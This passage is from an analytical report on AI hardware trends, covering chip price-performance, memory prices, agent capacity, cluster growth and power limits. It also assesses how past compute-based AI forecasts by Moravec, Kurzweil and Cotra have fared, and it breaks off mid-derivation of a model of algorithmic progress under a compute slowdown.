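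If each doubling of density takes 14 percent more research, as the figures from Bloom and his co-authors suggest, a tenfold increase in research effort would be enough for roughly 17 more doublings at the old pace. That is more than the fifteen or so doublings that would shrink a transistor to the size of one atom. The estimate is generous, since density growth has already slowed and recent doublings must have been harder than the average. But it suggests that if AI did supply that much research, atomic size and manufacturing would limit density before a shortage of ideas did. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a related point about the whole economy, that large numbers of AI researchers would help most if research is what is scarce.

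Cheaper design could matter more for users in the slow lane, who are stuck with ordinary processors. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that making a specialised chip with leading-edge technology cost about $80 million in 2018, which a company could recover only in a large market. If AI cut that cost to a tenth, a company could recover it by selling roughly a tenth as many chips, and some of these users could afford hardware designed for their own work.

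## Separating better chips from more chips in the current record

An airline that doubles its fleet can carry twice as many passengers, even if the new aircraft fly no faster. Computing capacity can likewise grow without better chips. Suppose chips stopped improving, manufacturers sold the same number every year, and each chip lasted six years. The total in use would still rise to six times the first year's sales before levelling off.

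The chips that Broadcom makes for Google are increasing in both number and power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that shipments rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip must have been about 20 percent more powerful.

For the whole market, it is easier to count dollars than chips:

growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

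The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. If spending were flat, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Over a decade, it would grow about 54-fold instead of nearly 10,000-fold.

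### How the split has changed

Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance covers 24 kinds of chip. Epoch multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as an improvement. It then divides the total for all chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90 percent range for the yearly gain is 36 to 66 percent, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

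The average conceals large swings. These figures come from adding up the spending on each chip in Epoch AI's data:

| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1-fold | No gain | 4.0-fold |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

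In 2023, buyers quadrupled their spending within nine months, mostly on NVIDIA's H100, but got no more computation per dollar. By 2025, gains in computation per dollar contributed more to the growth of total computing power than extra spending did, because most of the money was going to NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Growth in total computing power slowed throughout these three years, so that measure alone would not show that computation per dollar was improving faster.

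That acceleration may just be catching up after a flat period. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. Over nine years, that is also an increase of 49 percent a year.

Epoch AI's average also mixes two kinds of price. It counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but counts NVIDIA's chips at prices that include NVIDIA's large profits. If Google replaced some NVIDIA chips with its own, measured price-performance would rise even if neither company's chips had improved.

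### What each chip can do

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 chips that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. In the table below, bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's processor and its separate memory.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
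| 16-bit operations per second | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 15% | 5 years |
| Power draw | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit operations per second, per dollar | 41% | 2 years |
| Memory capacity per dollar | 9% | 8 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9 years |

Chips' arithmetic speed has improved much faster than their memory bandwidth. A chip with a hundred times the arithmetic speed but only ten times the bandwidth will spend much of its time waiting for data, unless programmers can reuse each number many times once it arrives.

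Part of the gain in arithmetic speed came from changes that engineers can't repeat. NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and, a year later, units designed for the multiplications that AI needs. Together they raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Computation per joule among the fastest chips rose 55 percent a year over the 18 years. Without that tenfold jump, it would have risen about 37 percent a year.

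A figure near 35 percent also fits other evidence. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the gain at 34 percent a year for leading AI clusters. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Together, these growth rates imply about 33 percent more computation per watt each year.

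The most recent gains at a fixed precision are smaller. According to the specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, NVIDIA's B300 of 2025 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and draws 1,100 watts. At 16 bits it should perform half as many, or about 2.0 × 10^12 per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100 of 2022. Efficiency at 16 bits therefore improved by about 45 percent in three years, a rate of one doubling every five or six years. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process directly, the B300 performs about 1.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 4.5 times the H100's best at 8 bits. Most of the gain available from shorter numbers has now been achieved.

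NVIDIA has let its chips get slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which climate models and other scientific programs often need. Their speed at it peaked with the H100 in 2022, and a rival chip from AMD is about 63 times as fast at it as NVIDIA's B300. Engineers could build a faster 64-bit chip, but NVIDIA's main customers want the silicon used for AI.

Memory capacity, by contrast, has grown about twice as fast as the long-run trend. It more than tripled in three years, from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 270 on the B300.

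### Memory gets dearer

Memory prices have recently undone some of these gains. The price of DRAM fell about 36 percent a year for decades, but soared in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

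DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, according to TrendForce estimates reported in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). The main cause was demand from AI. Memory makers also gave priority to high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. In November, TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce forecast $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest HBM. At those prices, 270 gigabytes of HBM would cost between about $6,500 and $12,000, compared with around $26,000 for a whole H100 in 2025.

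These increases affect how much computing power a budget can buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, and that memory would take 47 percent of it in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If 2025 spending is 100, total spending would rise from 198 in 2026 to 297 in 2027, while spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from 105 to 95.

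Epoch AI's price-performance data end in 2025, before most of this increase, so the 49 percent rate may be too high for 2026. Capital spending provides a rough check. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at $230 billion in the third quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier. If the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold over the same year, each dollar of capital spending bought only about 15 percent more computing power. This spending includes buildings and equipment for later years, but the result, like the memory prices, suggests that the 49 percent rate may be too high.

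Scarcity can make old hardware more valuable. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 is now worth more than it was three years ago, although Epoch AI's price estimates for the chip fall slightly each year from 2023 to 2025. Technical progress normally makes an old chip cheaper, so a rise in its value would suggest that demand has grown faster than supply.

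### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster

From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold. Their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, according to a November 2026 finding by Epoch AI reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

Both figures cover the same chips, but the second uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once. Each request comes from an agent with a history of 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 1,000 new ones to process. The chip must keep the history in memory and read it repeatedly, so its score depends heavily on memory capacity, bandwidth and the links between chips. Blackwell chips improved all three. They supply about 73 percent of the world's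 estimated agent capacity but only half of its peak arithmetic speed.

The index measures potential rather than actual output. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated speed. The index puts a GB300 at eight times the agent capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a much larger gap, using figures that NVIDIA published from a different benchmark. In that test, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 an H200 ran. NVIDIA has an interest in choosing a favourable test, and a very large model suits chips with a lot of memory.

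Growth of 4.6-fold a year is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity sold kept growing at that rate, total capacity would grow about 3.6-fold in the next year, and its annual growth would then approach 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips should also bring a smaller improvement, since Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform to offer about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

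### The largest clusters and training runs

The biggest AI projects have grown faster than the industry as a whole because a few companies have taken a rising share of the chips. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size first, the record's doubling time will have lengthened from seven months to nearly 11.

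According to Heffernan, the 2025 study of AI clusters found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Together, these increased cluster performance 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware doubled every 13 months, so performance per dollar rose by about a third a year.

Heffernan cites an Epoch AI analysis of leading models since 2018, in which the number of chips used for training grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together these give 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute, and faster chips account for about a quarter of that growth. The split is approximate, because Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020.

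Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. A run that takes three months today would take almost two years after five more years of 1.5-fold annual growth, and by the time it finished, its developer would be using outdated chips and methods. Without longer runs, the other two sources of growth would raise training compute by only 2.4-fold a year.

A training run also cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and total capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of capacity doubles every year. A run that needed 5 percent of all capacity would need all of it after a little over four years. Leading developers are still far from that point, but they depend on growing faster than everyone else. Anthropic's spending on computing power, for example, is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

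### Which measures have stalled, slowed or sped up

| Measure | Earlier record | Latest record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.8-fold every two years in the late 1990s | A few gigahertz since the mid-2000s | Stalled |
| Area of an on-chip memory cell | Shrank with each generation | Same at 5, 3 and 2 nanometres | Stalled |
| 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest chips | Rose until 2022 | Lower than in 2022 | Reversed |
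| DRAM price | Fell 36% a year for 37 years | Rose about 4.5-fold in a year | Reversed |
| Transistor density | Doubled about every two years | Doubling in about nine years, on TSMC's plans | Slowed |
| 16-bit operations per joule | Rose about 35% a year | Rose about 13% a year from the H100 to the B300 | Slowed |
| Computing power sold each quarter | Grew about sixfold a year in 2023 | Has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Slowed |
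| Training compute of the largest models | Grew 4–5-fold a year from 2010 | Has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 | Steady |
| Price-performance | Rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 | Roughly doubled each year until the end of 2025 | Sped up |
| Memory capacity per chip | Doubled every 3.3 years | Doubled in about 1.7 years from the H100 to the B300 | Sped up |

Some of the latest rates compare only two chips or cover little more than a year, so a single new generation of chips could change them. Epoch AI found some sign that growth in computing power sold had slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown was not statistically significant. It may have been a lull between generations, because NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

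### What could stop the growth in spending

Electricity is one limit. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per joule grows 1.34-fold, the chips need nearly twice as much electricity every year. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At this pace, 30 gigawatts would become about 680 in five years, more than the United States uses on average. If the power supply stopped growing, computing power could grow only as fast as efficiency, doubling about every 2.4 years.

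Electricity may not be the first limit, though. Patel thinks American companies can find the power they need, and he expects the main constraint by 2030 to be the supply of lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones.

The bottleneck in chip supply has already moved. Epoch AI found that the limits on production in 2025 were HBM and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory), not the processors themselves. NVIDIA is reportedly considering stacks of eight layers of memory instead of twelve in its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 percent more chips. This would be a stronger form of the airline's choice, because it would increase the number of chips by making each one worse.

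AI companies have also benefited from taking over existing chip production. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for games, and could switch to making AI chips. That source of growth is running out. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brings in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue. If it took over the rest, it would grow by less than half, and after that, making more chips would require more factories.

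Factories and power plants take years to build, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this delay would itself slow investment. It estimated how long companies have to wait at different scales:

| Main constraint | Investment by one AI developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
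| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the scale of an AI system adds roughly a year to the time it takes to build. Investors don't know whether a much larger system will pay for itself, so Epoch AI expected them to expand in steps and check the returns before each expansion. Longer construction makes them wait longer to see those returns. At the time of the forecast, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this to around 2035.

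The argument depends on investors waiting for results. They could instead start several projects at once, or get permits before they have the funding. Some builders are also much faster than average. The first Colossus data centre took 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes up to two years. Capital spending rose 118 percent, with no sign yet of the slowdown that Epoch AI expected. But most of these companies now spend more than their operations bring in, so lenders could force them to wait.

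### The slowdown that CSET forecast in 2022

Other researchers had predicted an earlier end to the growth in training compute. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as a famous model from 2012, and wrote that growth at this rate could not last long and might already be slowing. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion in the data passing between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace.

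A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3-fold a year. Growth since 2020 has been close to that, at fivefold a year (Epoch AI gives a range of four to six), so by this measure the slowdown didn't happen. CSET's prediction of a slowdown looks better against the trend that OpenAI researchers reported in 2018, because that trend, a doubling every 3.4 months or more than tenfold growth a year, did end.

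CSET had identified real obstacles. Training costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year, and chips are still scarce. But companies were willing to pay far more than before, especially after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that people would use the results. CSET also expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for only part of the lost growth. Hardware did improve, but if training costs had stayed flat, getting more computing per dollar would have raised training compute only about 1.4-fold a year. The rest of the fivefold annual growth came from higher spending, so that part could end while chips are still improving.

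## Comparing computers with brains, and how those forecasts fared

Long before anyone tracked training compute, forecasters dated machine intelligence by comparing computers with brains. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, extended the trend in price-performance, and read off the year when an affordable computer would perform as many:

date = today + D × log₂(B/P)

B is the brain's speed, P is the speed that the chosen budget buys today, and D is the doubling time.

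At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, going by Epoch AI's average for all AI chips sold. If a brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, about 230 times as many, the trend has to continue for 7.8 more doublings. These are the resulting dates for that estimate and for two others:

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 3.4 years |
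|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^15 | 2034 | 2041 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2039 | 2053 |
| 2 × 10^17 | 2045 | 2064 |

A tenfold change in the brain estimate moves the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 5.6 years at the faster pace and 11 years at the slower one. If the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait is also twice as long.

An error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date only slightly when computing power grows quickly, but much more when it grows slowly. People who use this method often say such errors hardly matter. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the hardware curve but objects to the labels that equate points on it with the brains of animals. The usual reply, he writes, is that the labels may be off by a year or two. If doubling took nine years, as it would for transistor density on TSMC's plans, an error of a factor of ten would shift the date by 30 years. If growth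 stopped below the brain's level, the method would give no date.

### Moravec's estimate from the eye

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
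3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, since a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

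Moravec expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. In 1998, AI programs typically ran on machines that performed 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, so reaching 10^14 would take 17.6 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s, that would happen in 2024. He thought the pace had since quickened to a doubling every year.

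Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had risen 100-fold by then. He recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he started in the 1970s with 10^12, based on a count of switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. That raised the estimate tenfold, but his forecast date hardly changed because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

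### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used a higher brain estimate and a steeper growth curve. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computation around 2023.

Kurzweil based his curve on 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines were of five successive kinds, starting with the electromechanical ones used in the 1890 US census, and he argued that a new kind takes over whenever the old one's S-curve flattens. He also found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

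Kurzweil's explanation is a feedback loop. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. With constant spending, this gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising. The formula he fitted to the data is

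calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula has no ceiling, and the model leaves out the rising difficulty of research that Bloom and his co-authors measured.

In 2005 Kurzweil lowered his estimate to 10^16 and moved the date to around 2020, according to Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005). He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He dated the Singularity, a transformation of human life through merging with machines, to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, says he treats the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

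*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity. He expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. The machines built each year would then match the computing power of all living human brains, which he put at 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, so each year's machines would be a billion times as powerful as all those brains. AI Impacts could not see why the transformation would need that extra factor of a billion instead of happening in the 2030s.

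The hardware step is harder to believe. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, or one every six months for fifteen years. Even if each calculation erased only one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, a machine performing 10^26 per second would draw about 290 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost more than the machine within two days. Kurzweil's date therefore requires something like reversible computing, which nobody has made practical.

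In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. His 2001 formula, however, gives about 220,000-fold growth from 2005 to 2023, with a doubling time of 11 months by the end. By his own figures, the acceleration had stopped. He had also cut his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14, a hundredth of the 2005 figure, which made up for the shortfall.

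### How far the chart depends on its points

Critics reply that Kurzweil chose the points on his chart selectively. He described the 49 machines only as famous ones, and a machine may be famous because it was unusually fast for its price. The 2024 chart uses a clearer rule, plotting the best price-performance anyone had achieved. But a record can only rise or stay level, so this chart can't show computing getting more expensive. The record can also pass from one type of product to another, or to chips that use lower-precision numbers.

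The choice of machines can't explain the whole rise. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^-5 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900, and $1,000 now buys about 10^14, an increase by a factor of 10^19. Choosing different machines might move a point by a factor of only ten or a hundred.

Over a decade or two, however, the choice of doubling time matters a great deal. AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of price-performance, which is close to the best available, and found a doubling time of 3.7 years in data up to early 2017. At that rate, price-performance grows about tenfold in twelve years, compared with about 500-fold at Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months. The two rates cover different periods, but anyone forecasting a date has to choose between rates like these.

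### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful model, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much it would take to run one.

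She started from a brain that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was all the computation performed by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10^41 FLOP. Other anchors were based on the computation needed to train a neural network as large as a brain. She gave each anchor a weight and worked out when a developer could afford the computation required.

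Her main assumptions about what developers could afford were:

- Computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years and levels off later in the century, after a gain of around a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches about 1 percent of the largest economy's output.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit.

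Cotra's median date was about 2050. The hardware ceiling, a millionfold gain, had little effect on it because reaching that ceiling at her pace would take fifty years. A lower ceiling would have mattered more. Assuming free chips and the most efficient conventional electronics, the estimates of Ho and colleagues allow a gain of only about 2,200-fold from 2023. If prices fell at Cotra's rate, computing would reach that limit around 2051.

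Her assumption about spending in 2025 was good. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023, so $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10^26 FLOP at that rate. Training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Her hardware assumption was slightly too cautious.

Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI estimated that they improved 2.5-fold a year in computer vision, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Over a decade that is 10,000-fold, compared with between 10-fold and 32-fold at Cotra's rates.

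In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from scale, but describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. It puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

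Epoch AI's own 2023 model shows how much the forecast depends on the target. It kept Cotra's structure but replaced the brain estimate with an estimate of how much computation a model would need before expert judges could hardly tell its scientific writing from a person's. Its median date was 2029, about two decades before Cotra's, with a 10 percent chance of a date after 2084. Later forecasts based on time horizons don't use a brain estimate either.

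### The forecasts of levelling off

The sceptics also made predictions, though fewer of them gave dates. Stross did not say when growth in components per chip would end, but he compared computing in 2007 with transport in the 1930s, some 35 years before travel speeds flattened, which would put the end somewhere around 2040. Harrowell quotes Stross's prediction that the industry would then split into expensive, well-designed machines and very cheap ones, before a recession.

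Stross also doubted that better hardware would make computers correspondingly more capable. In a passage Frase quotes, he pointed out that computers' performance had risen much faster than the complexity of the problems they could solve. For many problems, the computation required grows faster than the size of the problem, and theorists had not improved algorithms as quickly as engineers had improved machines.

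Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, disputed that change grows exponentially. In 2002 he fitted a logistic curve to a list of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He put the fastest change at about the end of the twentieth century, so later milestones should come further apart. His result has the same problem as Kurzweil's, because it depends on which events are on the list.

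Modis also replied to Kurzweil's claim that growth explodes after a "knee" in the curve. If the curve is really logistic, Modis argued, a quantity at the knee can grow only by about another factor of 100. But an exponential curve has no knee. Where it appears to bend sharply depends on the scale of the chart, so the prediction can't be tested until someone fixes the starting date.

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, divided the number of important innovations in each period by the world's population and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. He predicted that it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. But the world had about four times as many people in 2000 as in 1900, so his measure would show a 75 percent fall over the century even if the number of innovations a year stayed constant.

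### The record to late 2026

| Forecast | Due | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | Around 2023 | About 230-fold short at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil: end of Moore's law | By 2019 | Density slowed from about 2020 but still grows |
| Kurzweil: strict Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Cotra: transformative AI | About 2050 | Not yet due; she moved it to 2040 |
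| Stross: components stop multiplying | No date | Slower growth, no stop |
| Modis: 100-fold growth left | No date | About 300-fold since 2005 |
| Huebner: Dark Age rate of innovation | 2024 | Wrong for computing |

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time. A $270 graphics card from 2023 performs about 2.1 × 10^13 operations per second, and $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now, enough to buy seven such cards. These are peak speeds on simple arithmetic, and the price excludes the rest of the computer, but his forecast runs until 2030.

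Hardware fell short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of 230, or about 120 after adjusting for inflation since 2001. He had assumed that the simpler calculations of neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, but chips designed for AI have already achieved much of that saving, which leaves less of it to close the gap. His most accurate hardware prediction, which the sceptics also made, was that shrinking transistors would become difficult by about 2020.

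The figure for Modis starts from 2005, when Kurzweil's book came out. AI Impacts' doubling time implies about eightfold growth by 2016, and NVIDIA's data centre chips improved 37-fold per dollar from 2016 to 2025. If the knee came in the early 2020s, where Kurzweil now puts it, the 100-fold limit is still untested. The recession Stross forecast has not happened. Neither he nor Cegłowski foresaw how many chips AI developers would buy.

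### Why enough hardware was not enough

In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer performed 10^14 calculations per second, Moravec's figure for a whole brain, but no one could make it hold a conversation. If capability followed from hardware alone, machines should have matched people by then.

Moravec's answer was that supercomputers were too valuable for AI research, because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. Progress would have to wait until AI researchers could afford the power. He cited the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. Progress in reading text, recognising speech and driving picked up once researchers got faster machines in the 1990s.

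In an exchange published with the paper, the economist Robin Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's machine or on the largest one available to any researcher. Hanson pointed out that if the typical machine set the pace, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Something like this absurd case has since happened, as a few companies now train the leading models on the largest clusters in the world.

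The $1,000 computer turned out to be the wrong milestone because developers were willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. They could justify this because they could sell copies of it to millions of people. Moravec had foreseen the method, but not how much developers would spend. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge training sets, and cheaper machines to run copies of the result.

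Learning also took far more computation than the brain estimates suggested. A brain working at the rate Moravec estimated would need about 160,000 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training. Even at Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 operations per second, it would need about 800 years. Yet METR finds that the best models are weaker at tasks that need judgment.

Kurzweil always said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copying its design. AI Impacts noted that he never compared the pace of that research with the pace of hardware progress. Developers instead produced most of the software by training large neural networks on text. His date of 2029 may still prove about right, despite his errors about both the hardware curve and the route to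 the software.

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts also told AI researchers that computing had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if it had become only five times cheaper. The answer should be 75 percent if progress is proportional to computation per dollar, and about 46 percent if each doubling brings an equal step of progress. Respondents typically expected a substantial loss, though not a halt. Nobody can rerun the decade to test these opinions. They also concern a time when developers spent far less on training, so progress depended more on falling prices.

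## Working out what a hardware slowdown would do to AI forecasts

Effective compute, the quantity behind many AI forecasts, grows through three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while price-performance has improved about 1.49-fold a year, so spending on training must have grown about 3.4-fold a year. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year for leading models.

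Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year. If chips stopped improving and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow tenfold a year instead of 15-fold, and would take 5.9 years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in five. The delay would be much longer if the chip plateau also discouraged investors. If spending stopped growing too, algorithms alone would take more than twelve years to reach that level.

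This accounting treats the three factors as independent, but researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

### How slower compute could slow the software

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what happens if algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments. Their model has two equations:

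Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The result follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β.
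2. That rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of A must therefore be λ/β times the growth rate of E.
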